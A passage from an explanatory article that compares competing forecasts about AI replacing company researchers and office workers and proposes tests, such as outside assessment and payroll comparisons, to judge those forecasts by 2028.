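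|---|---|---|
| Can AI replace a leading company's researchers? | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | No, because people will still have to connect and direct the work |
| Can AI do all white-collar work? | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | It can do many more tasks, but few whole jobs |
| What happens to office employment? | Large losses could begin, with Amodei's deadline in May 2030 | No mass layoffs caused by AI, though some careers suffer |

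It would help if both sides agreed now on how to judge their forecasts. For research, an outside assessor such as METR could judge whether a company's progress would continue at the same speed without its human researchers. For jobs, economists could keep comparing the payroll records of workers of all ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Repeating the study of software releases would show whether the other work needed to release software was catching up with coding.

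If no company can replace its researchers with AI by the end of 2028, the November forecast will have missed by at least a year. Mowshowitz says that would surprise but not shock him. If AI can replace them and American unemployment is still near 4%, Lifland and colleagues will have been right about capability, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption will have passed a hard test. A rapid loss of office jobs across all ages, without a recession to explain it, would be strong evidence against that view of adoption. Two years without such a loss would support it only weakly, since Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about decades.
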